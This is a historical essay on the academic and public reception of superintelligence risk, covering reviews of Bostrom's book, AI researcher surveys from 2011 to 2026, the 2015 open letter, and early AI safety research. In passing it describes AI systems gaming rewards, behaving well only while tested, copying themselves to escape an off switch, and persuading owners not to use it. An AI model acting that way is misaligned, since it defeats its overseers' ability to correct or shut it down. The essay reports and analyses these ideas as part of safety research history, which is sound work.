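The most searching review came from Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the chapters on the paths to superintelligence the best survey of the material he had seen, but rejected much of the rest of the book. *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal in the field, published the review in 2015. Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*.

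Davis first objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number that can grow almost without limit. Davis wrote that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that the expectation of a fast takeoff depends on it. MIRI replied that Bostrom had offered his equations "for illustration only", and that Chalmers had already stated the argument in terms of separate abilities. This answers the objection to a single number but not the one about speed, because each separate ability would need its own reason to keep growing.

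Davis also denied that more intelligence must bring much more power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, but this gave no animal control of the planet. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to people as people are to mice, and Davis asked why it might not be as an elephant is to a mouse. He was not impressed by speed either, because if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

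This last point is true but hardly helps him because, as MIRI replied, saving time is exactly the ability that worried Bostrom. People facing the fast mind Yudkowsky had imagined could not take a million times as long to respond. The better objection is that thinking is only part of research. MIRI conceded in a note that a machine that needed a new particle accelerator would have to wait for somebody to build it, giving people time to intervene.

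Davis's third and most interesting objection was to Bostrom's view that giving a machine ethics is very hard. Davis thought it one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and he could see no technical difficulty in then making it comply. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whom the machine could not influence, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He did not want the machine to look for a better morality than the human one, since it might find one that had no place for humans.

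The reply is the same one given to Hibbard's complaint about the smiling faces, that a machine can know what people want without wanting it. MIRI added a problem of timing. If programmers write the instruction before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "admirable" and "disapproved" themselves, and if they wait, they are relying on a machine whose goals they have not yet fixed. Language models have since supported the first half of Davis's argument, because they learned a great deal about human morality from human writing without any solution to the philosophical problems. Whether a system that can describe moral behaviour will reliably practise it is a separate question, and it was always Bostrom's main worry.

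Finally, Davis proposed an off switch that the machine could not find or block, attached to a small grenade if necessary. This would work against a robot in one place, but much less well against a program that had copied itself elsewhere or persuaded its owners not to press the switch. By Bostrom's reasoning, a capable machine with almost any goal would have a motive to do both. Davis did not dismiss the danger altogether, and he had no objection to rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, which he thought would not get in researchers' way in the foreseeable future.

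#### John Searle on consciousness

Searle, one of the best-known philosophers of mind, reviewed the book in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books, together with one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He relied on his 1980 "Chinese room" argument, which compares a computer to a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle held that computers are not conscious and therefore have no real beliefs or desires. He concluded that they could not have the malice needed to want to destroy humanity, so there was no danger of machines setting out to kill people on their own.

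Hibbard, whose own proposals Yudkowsky had once attacked, now took Bostrom's side on this point. In a short reply, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) argued that Searle had the matter backwards, because the danger lies in what a machine does. The mathematician Olle Häggström gave the fullest version of this argument in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, on Oxford University Press's blog. He granted for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires, and called what they have instead "z-desires". A chess program that has adjusted itself by playing many games may acquire a z-desire to put both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to, and it can beat its opponent even if that desire is not real. Häggström saw no reason why a more capable program could not likewise acquire a z-desire to get rid of people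 who are in its way.

Searle had already admitted that a computer might in principle reproduce all of a brain's outward behaviour, so he could not defend his conclusion by claiming that nothing unconscious can plan as well as a person. This left his conclusion without support. Bostrom had also anticipated him in a note in the book, which Searle did not discuss. The note mentions Searle by name and sets aside, as apparently irrelevant, the question of whether a machine could have "true intentionality", the capacity for its thoughts to be really about something.

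Searle's review probably helped the subject more than his own side of the argument. Bringsjord, one of the firmest sceptics in the symposium on Chalmers, published an attempted refutation of Searle. Pietarinen then tried to refute Bringsjord in a peer-reviewed conference paper, *What your computer still can't know*. Philosophers were now arguing about Bostrom's book without an invitation from him or his friends.

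### Musk, Gates and a wider public

The book also reached people who never read philosophy journals. Sandberg and Ough both call it a bestseller but give no sales figures. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. According to Ough, Sam Altman, then the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, and Parfit reportedly thought it an important work. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on dangers from future technology, and the following month *The New Yorker* published a long profile of him.

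Storytelling helped, because readers could remember the book's opening fable without following any equations. In the fable, which is the source of the owl on the cover, some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the chick as a servant. One bad-tempered sparrow wants them to learn how to tame owls first, but the others go off to look for the egg. Bostrom marks the story as unfinished.

Most of the public debate had little to do with the book's arguments. Brundage complained that many opinion pieces answered Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, even though Bostrom had argued for early research precisely because the machines might be decades away. MIRI thought that most people had learned only that Stephen Hawking found AI scary. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher lecturing at Gresham College in London, argued that science fiction had helped revive the idea of superintelligence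 in Bostrom's book.

Yet the public reception seems to have raised the subject's standing more than the scholarly reviews did, at least in the first two years. By the time Thorn's and Brundage's reviews appeared in the summer of 2015, leading AI researchers had already signed an open letter on the subject and Musk had given $10 million for research. The reviews by Davis, Thorn and Brundage were also short, about a dozen pages together, and editors commission book reviews routinely. The reviews show little more than that scholars found the book respectable. Thorn's plan to teach a university course from it, one chapter a week, is better evidence of academic standing, because a teacher has to think a subject worth a term of students' time.

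Public attention brought in money and made silence awkward for AI researchers, which reviews could not do. Sandberg dates a substantial rise in the Institute's funding from the book's success, and journalists and relatives were now asking researchers whether Musk was right. Bostrom had once explained the growth of bioethics by pointing to doctors and politicians who wanted advice, and by 2015 people with power wanted advice about superintelligence too.

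Scholarly respectability still mattered because it affected who would listen. Kurzweil had also reached a large public but persuaded few academics. Bostrom was an Oxford professor, a university press published his book, and two of its main theses had already appeared in a refereed journal. A researcher who had heard of the book from Musk could find arguments in it to answer.

### The book's assumptions in 2026

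Bostrom was right to expect that AI would arrive before brain emulation and that money and talent would pour in as machines became more capable.

Two of the sudden gains that Bostrom expected after machines reached human level, from reading the internet and from using more hardware, came mostly before that point. A commenter on Grace's summary objected in 2014 that a machine would surely have read most of the internet already, as a way of becoming intelligent, and would probably have been using a great deal of hardware too. Developers went on to train large language models on enormous amounts of text, with as many chips as they could afford, long before the models could match people at most work.

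Programmers do not write a machine's goals in code, as was once expected, either. Developers train a model on human writing and then reward the answers that people prefer. According to Ough, two former members of the Institute, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, helped create this method. The resulting systems resemble people much more than a sand-counting machine would. But training has a version of the same problem, because a system can learn to produce what its judges approve of instead of what they want, and nobody can tell which it has learned by reading its code.

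No project has pulled decisively ahead. Several companies have built systems of similar ability, and rivals have usually matched a new advance within months. This is closer to what Hanson expected, but it does not refute Bostrom, whose argument was about what happens after the crossover, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI.

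## AI researchers and the question of superintelligence, 2008 to 2017

The philosophers who answered Chalmers and reviewed Bostrom could judge whether an argument was sound, but they did not build AI systems. Most AI researchers had paid superintelligence little attention. Their main professional society in the United States, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the subject in 2008, two years before Chalmers's article.

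### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, all established researchers, including Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni and Sebastian Thrun. Nobody from the Future of Humanity Institute or the Singularity Institute sat on the panel, but its terms of reference named Good and Vinge and included responding to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

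After months of email and telephone calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, and the chairs liked the parallel but did not take it far. The biologists had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress.

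Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" among the leading researchers on the panel. The panel was equally doubtful that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman did not give that explanation themselves, apart from remarking on the field's steady pace, and did not say which step of Good's argument the panel rejected.

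The panel wanted more research on ways to understand and verify how complex systems behave, so that they would behave unexpectedly less often. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms. Chalmers supplied much of that a year later, though not at their request. Another subgroup worried that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to write malicious software, which nobody had yet done as far as the chairs knew.

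Press coverage gave a different impression of the meeting, with *The New York Times* running the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Three years later, in 2012, *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the text, still as an interim report, under the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). In a response printed with it, one commentator was relaxed about the lack of urgency and thought nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would join the effort over time, mostly for happy reasons.

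### The textbook of 2009

At the end of the same year, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than a thousand universities have used the book. In a section on ethics and risks, they listed six harms that AI might cause. Most were familiar, such as lost jobs and lost accountability, but the last was that success in AI might mean the end of the human race.

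They described three ways a system could do serious damage. It might misjudge the state of the world, such as a driverless car misjudging the position of another car. It might have the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering, for example, could do so by eliminating humans. Or it might learn to behave in ways nobody intended, which they considered the most serious case. They then quoted Good on the ultraintelligent machine, objected that every earlier technology had eventually stopped growing exponentially, and cited Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* for the idea of Friendly AI.

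Textbook coverage came unusually early because textbook authors choose what to include and Russell had long been interested in the question. The first edition, in 1995, already had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. The 2009 passage takes up only a few pages in a book of more than a thousand, and a lecturer could easily skip it. It shows that two highly respected researchers thought students should encounter the question, but the panel is better evidence of what their colleagues thought.

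### The Oxford meetings

The Institute had few ties to AI researchers at this point and began to build them. At its Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011, where Hassabis spoke, 35 people filled in a questionnaire. Sixteen of them worked in AI, robotics, computer science or engineering, and six in philosophy.

In December 2012 the Institute hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's, and a linked meeting, AGI Impacts, on risks and consequences. They drew 111 people between them, only seven of whom came for AGI Impacts alone. The Institute had found its audience by hosting a technical conference, but that audience was unusual. Most AI researchers then worked on narrow problems such as planning or speech recognition, and only a small minority tried to build general intelligence directly. People who spend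 their careers on a goal tend to think it achievable, so this minority needed little persuading that AGI might have consequences.

Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had come to Oxford for the Martin School's technology programme, attracted more sceptical participants. In 2011 he had organised a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, where Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known philosophical critic, gave a keynote. The second conference took place in Oxford in September 2013. Sandberg names Russell, who gave the keynote, and Dennett as its most notable guests. Russell's appearance probably helped the Institute more than the whole AGI conference did, because his standing rested on decades of work unrelated to superintelligence.

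### Asking the experts, 2011 to 2013

The Institute also surveyed people at its meetings. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports answers from about 41 per cent of those at the Winter Intelligence Conference. Respondents estimated when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Two people implied that it would never happen. Many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from such a machine.

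Respondents also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson computer would beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in a contest that was decided within a month. The median answer was 64.5 per cent, and Watson won. The philosophers were the most doubtful, at 50 per cent, though the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise an informal poll of a self-selected group and advised taking it with "a large grain of salt".

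Müller and Bostrom made a more serious attempt in 2012 and 2013, when they sent the same short questionnaire to four groups (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). They avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence", which annoyed some researchers, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of the first such machine, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

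| Group | Replies | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after | Chance of a bad or extremely bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki conference, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI meetings, 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
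| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the last column adds up mean probabilities. Müller and Bostrom wrote in summary that experts put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends heavily on the mix of respondents. The two groups of conference-goers supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and respondents in the other two groups, who mostly did technical work in AI, put the chance at about one in five. The gap is wider for existential catastrophe, to which the AGI group gave 24 per cent and the most cited authors 8 per cent.

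The groups also disagreed about methods. When asked what might contribute most to such a machine, 46 per cent of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, the subject of the Institute's long 2008 report, but none of the most cited authors did.

Müller and Bostrom knew that people who find the topic silly are less likely to answer. Dreyfus told them he would not think of responding to "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether refusals had distorted the results, they picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by email, and three then responded. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies are too few to show much either way, and a sceptic as firm as Dreyfus would not have been among them. They also excluded anyone who answered "never" from the medians. For the 90 per cent date, that was 28 people, or 16.5 per cent of the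 total, so the median with them included would have been somewhat later than the reported 2075.

Computer scientists were already divided over the risk from intelligent machines forty years before the Institute's poll. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. In a 2006 poll at a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a much higher standard than "most human professions", which probably explains much of the difference from Müller and Bostrom's results.

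### Opposite headlines in 2016

Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book, led the next large survey in 2016. She and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 people, about 21 per cent, replied. The sample was much better because the conferences had chosen papers for their technical merit, not for an interest in the future. The survey also used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

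The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. The question closest in form to those in older surveys gave a median of 2057, and AI Impacts, Grace's research group, noted that comparable medians in those surveys ran from 2035 to 2050. The later date may reflect the harder definition as much as any extra caution. Seven years after the AAAI panel, the typical researcher still thought Good's intelligence explosion possible but improbable. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching high-level intelligence.

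Oren Etzioni, who had sat on that panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the public had the wrong idea. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), quoted his main objection that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program or a search engine can be extremely good at its task without having any aims of its own. But this is little reassurance about machines in general, because somebody may choose to build autonomous ones, as Chalmers had expected someone would.

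In 2016 Etzioni ran a poll of his own. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 Fellows of AAAI, an honour for distinguished researchers, and asked when they thought it would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent:

- in the next 10 years: 0 per cent;
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent;
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent;
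- never: 25 per cent.

Etzioni described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so counted 92.5 per cent of the Fellows as agreeing with him. *MIT Technology Review* published his article under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

Stuart Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he objected to Etzioni's conclusion. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not about a threat to humanity, and had then treated a distant date as a lack of concern. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The same numbers would have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence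 is inevitable.

The two surveys do not conflict. A researcher who held the median views of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey would have given an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and then only an even chance of superintelligence in the following 30 years. Etzioni's 25-year period ended in 2041, so the same researcher would have chosen "more than 25 years" in his survey, and could still have put the chance of a bad outcome at one in five.

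Dafoe and Russell also overreached a little. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad effect. But only 29 of the hundred had answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Their stronger point did not depend on any survey, because Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near, and his case for early work would stand even if every expert expected it to arrive late.

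Etzioni replied graciously, apologising for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work and said that the remaining disagreements would be resolved in time.

### The newest comparable survey

Grace repeated her survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, this time with researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The 2023 survey drew 2,778 replies, from 15 per cent of the people contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. No later survey with published results uses the same questions with the same kind of researcher.

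| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 people at an Oxford conference | virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| 2013 | 29 of the 100 most cited AI authors | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2050 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2016 | the same survey | every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2136 |
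| 2022 | 738 machine-learning authors | every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2023 | the same survey | every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The forecast for "every task" moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT. On the most cautious reading of the table, researchers revise their expectations when they see new machines and change them little in between.

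The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is stranger. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet Grace and her colleagues got dates 69 years apart from random groups of the same population, and they could not fully explain why. Part of the reason may be that they asked the group forecasting occupations to think first about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about the last job that machines would take over. The form of the question also mattered, so a single survey can support both early and late headlines. People who had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who had to give the chance for fixed dates implied 34 years.

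Grace and colleagues described an argument for an intelligence explosion much like Good's. In this argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, each advance speeds up the next, and progress becomes more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of high-level machine intelligence was 10 per cent, the same as in 2016. Many respondents seem to find the reasoning plausible but doubt that progress would be so fast.

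The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but individual answers varied considerably. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, while 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and many people belonged to both groups. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, between 41 and 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The share was highest when the question specified that people failed to control AI, even though this is only one way AI could cause extinction and so should have been rated less likely. Different people answered each version, and chance may account for the gap, but respondents clearly do not have estimates of small probabilities that are precise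 to within a few percentage points.

Critics have also questioned who took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of conferences left out the main ones on AI and ethics. She had ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers for unpaid work. Grace and colleagues did pay respondents, and they kept the invitation vague so that people would not choose to answer because of the topic. Only about one respondent in ten had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That sample was an improvement on the one from 2011, when the average respondent rated the subject as close to a research interest. The funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, so the choice of questions was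 not neutral even if the choice of people was fair.

More recent figures measure other things. In July 2025, Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey would be out soon, according to the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers that a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with an 80 per cent success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new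 model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. The questions differed, so the figures suggest a shift in the expected direction but do not prove one.

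### The turn of 2015

Bart Selman publicly changed his mind, or at least his tone, after signing the panel's sceptical report in 2009. Answering Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire in 2013, he commented that recent successes were "both exciting and somewhat concerning" (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*). The fullest account of the change is in his *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website, probably from its first big meeting. Selman recalled there that the panel had seen no great urgency, and that warnings had come from outside AI and had struck members as alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

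Selman's main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply the input. Neural networks could now supply it, which made all the older techniques more useful at once. Their core ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman took this as support for Moravec's old view that hardware was the bottleneck. Hardly anyone had predicted the advance, and many researchers had given up on neural networks.

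Selman's reasons include no philosophical arguments. Slides are brief, and he was only one man, but their absence fits the later surveys, in which opinion jumped after a striking new product. The philosophers' work seems to have mattered instead because it had already described and named the problem by the time researchers began to worry. Selman's list of remedies includes "Friendly AI by design", which is Yudkowsky's phrase, with Russell's name beside it.

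#### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Max Tegmark, Bostrom's co-author on the *Nature* note of 2005, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer behind Skype, and three others. From 2 to 5 January 2015 they held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the opportunities and challenges of AI. Bostrom, Hassabis, Russell and Musk attended. The organisers kept journalists out so that researchers could discuss an embarrassing subject without press coverage.

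The open letter from the meeting is short and mild. It lists the benefits AI might bring, calls for research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and sums this up by saying that they "must do what we want them to do". It does not mention superintelligence, an intelligence explosion or extinction. Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Norvig and Hassabis signed it, as did three pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. More than 8,000 people eventually added their names.

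A signature on this letter is weak evidence that the signer feared superintelligence, because the letter called for research that both sceptics and worriers already supported. The AAAI panel, though sceptical, had asked for much the same research in 2009.

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, one of the Institute's first technical researchers on AI safety, made the stronger claims in an accompanying paper on research priorities. Most of it covers near-term questions about jobs, liability for driverless cars and autonomous weapons. The three researchers divided the technical work into four questions.

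- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, according to its specification.
- Validity asks whether they specified the right system, since one that meets its specification perfectly can still do harm.
- Security asks whether outsiders can tamper with it.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system after they have found that they built it wrongly.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" then applied the same four questions to much more capable machines and returned to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It quoted the AAAI panel's doubts and replied that the probability need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Chalmers had used the same argument for having a hundred people think about the singularity, and it now appeared in a document that thousands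 of engineers had endorsed, at least by association.

#### The first grants

Days after the letter appeared, Musk promised $10 million for research along these lines. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals, received nearly 300, and had reviewers rank them. In July 2015 it announced 37 grants worth about $7 million, with Open Philanthropy contributing part of the money. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy research led by Bostrom. Russell received a grant for work on giving machines human values. Dietterich, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman, all members of the AAAI panel, also received grants.

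These grants are better evidence of academic standing than Martin's gift of 2005, because applicants had to compete and specialists compared their plans. The grants still depended on a rich man's concern, though, and the reviewers worked for an organisation with a cause. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2008 that a large sum for Friendly AI would lead a thousand scientists to reword their existing proposals, and some of the funded work does look like existing research under a new name. Veloso's project was about robots that explain their decisions and Wellman's was about trading programs that might destabilise financial markets. Both would have made sense without the idea of superintelligence. But the money also gave mainstream researchers a reason to be seen working on the subject, which may have mattered more at this stage than the results.

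### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which described practical work that machine-learning researchers could do. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. They set out five problems and illustrated each with an office cleaning robot. Earlier versions of several of these problems had appeared in writing on superintelligence.

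| Problem | The cleaning robot's version | An older version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round | Bostrom's machine of 2002, which turns the solar system into a calculator |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | Yudkowsky's machine that seizes its own reward button |
| Scalable oversight | It must tell rubbish from lost property without asking about every item | People trying to judge the work of a machine cleverer than they are |
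| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | None in particular |
| Distributional shift | It uses methods from a factory floor in an office | Yudkowsky's tank detector, which had learned the weather |

The treatment of side effects shows how the restatement worked. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room, and loses 1 point for the time it takes to walk round a vase. It will go straight through the vase, because nobody told it that vases matter. Its designers cannot list everything that matters, so Amodei and colleagues considered a general penalty on change:

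score = R − λ·d(s, s₀)

Here R is the reward for the task, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, s is its state now, d measures how different the two are, and λ sets how heavily change counts. If a broken vase costs 5 points, the robot goes round. But the penalty covers every change, including ones that other people make, so the robot now has a motive to stop anyone else from moving the furniture. A better rule compares the room with the state it would have been in if the robot had done nothing:

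score = R − λ·d(s, s′)

where s′ is that hypothetical state. The robot no longer minds what others do. The difficulty has moved into d, because somebody still has to define a measure on which a broken vase counts as a big change and a moved box as a small one. A graduate student can test ideas about this in a simulated room in an afternoon, which nobody could do with Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would seek resources. Yet it is recognisably the same worry, that a machine will trample on whatever its goal leaves out.

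Amodei and colleagues kept the older literature's central claim, that a capable system may pursue a goal other than the one its makers intended, but dropped the intelligence explosion, the single dominant machine and human extinction. They wrote that accidents can be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They cited critics on this point, including Ernest Davis in his review of *Superintelligence*.

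The restatement also left out a problem that does not depend on extremes, that of a machine that understands it is being tested and behaves well until it no longer has to, as Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does. A cleaning robot that hides a mess under a rug is cheating without a plan of this kind. No system in 2016 could have had one, so the omission was reasonable for a paper about experiments that people could run at once. But a researcher could work on all five problems without encountering the one Bostrom considered the most treacherous.

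In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark described an example, a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. It was meant to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Researchers now had a video of the problem, which Yudkowsky had illustrated with a possibly apocryphal story about tanks.

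Superintelligence remained an acceptable topic among AI researchers. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large meeting, at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. Participants agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those present. Among these were that there should be planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI, and that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Hassabis, Bengio and LeCun were among the signatories.

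The rest of the profession moved more slowly. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Grace's surveys give a rough measure of the change. She and her colleagues asked researchers about Russell's version of the problem, that an advanced system may do exactly what it was asked and still produce a result nobody wanted. In 2023, 54 per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and the ratings were higher than in 2016. Over the same period, the share who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49 to 70 per cent. Even so, respondents did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

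## Growth, criticism and the closing of the Institute, 2016 to 2026

By 2017 AI researchers could discuss superintelligence at their own meetings, and the Future of Humanity Institute was growing quickly. The Institute closed in 2024, but this did little visible damage to the subject because most of the research had already moved elsewhere.

### The Institute at its largest

The success of *Superintelligence* brought the Institute much more money. Sandberg lists a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for a project on how to make decisions when risks are extremely uncertain. Unlike Martin, the council has specialists compare rival proposals, but the project was about precaution in general, not superintelligent machines.

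Open Philanthropy gave far more. The foundation spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and follows effective altruism, a movement Toby Ord helped to found that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. It gave the Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and promised up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Oxford Martin School reported that the second gift was the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, with £6 million committed at the start and further money set aside for hiring. The second gift was about ten times what the school had given the Institute in its first seven years, and a large part of it remained unspent.

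The Institute grew from four or five staff in 2006 to about 40 just before the pandemic. Allan Dafoe, who had co-written a reply to Etzioni with Russell, joined in 2017 and built a team on AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should manage AI. The team became the Institute's largest group. Another team worked on biological risks. A new programme gave young researchers two years at the Institute, and scholarships supported doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

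The new money also removed a pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. Earlier funders had asked for such papers, but the new donors, who shared the Institute's aims, did not. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the Institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Institute was becoming more famous but losing touch with the colleagues whose approval had once mattered most, and an academic from another department had the impression that Oxford's philosophers did not think much of it.

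### The freeze and the closure

The order of events matters for judging why the Institute closed.

- **2020:** The Faculty of Philosophy stopped the Institute from hiring and raising funds, with occasional exceptions.
- **2021:** The governance team left Oxford and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned.
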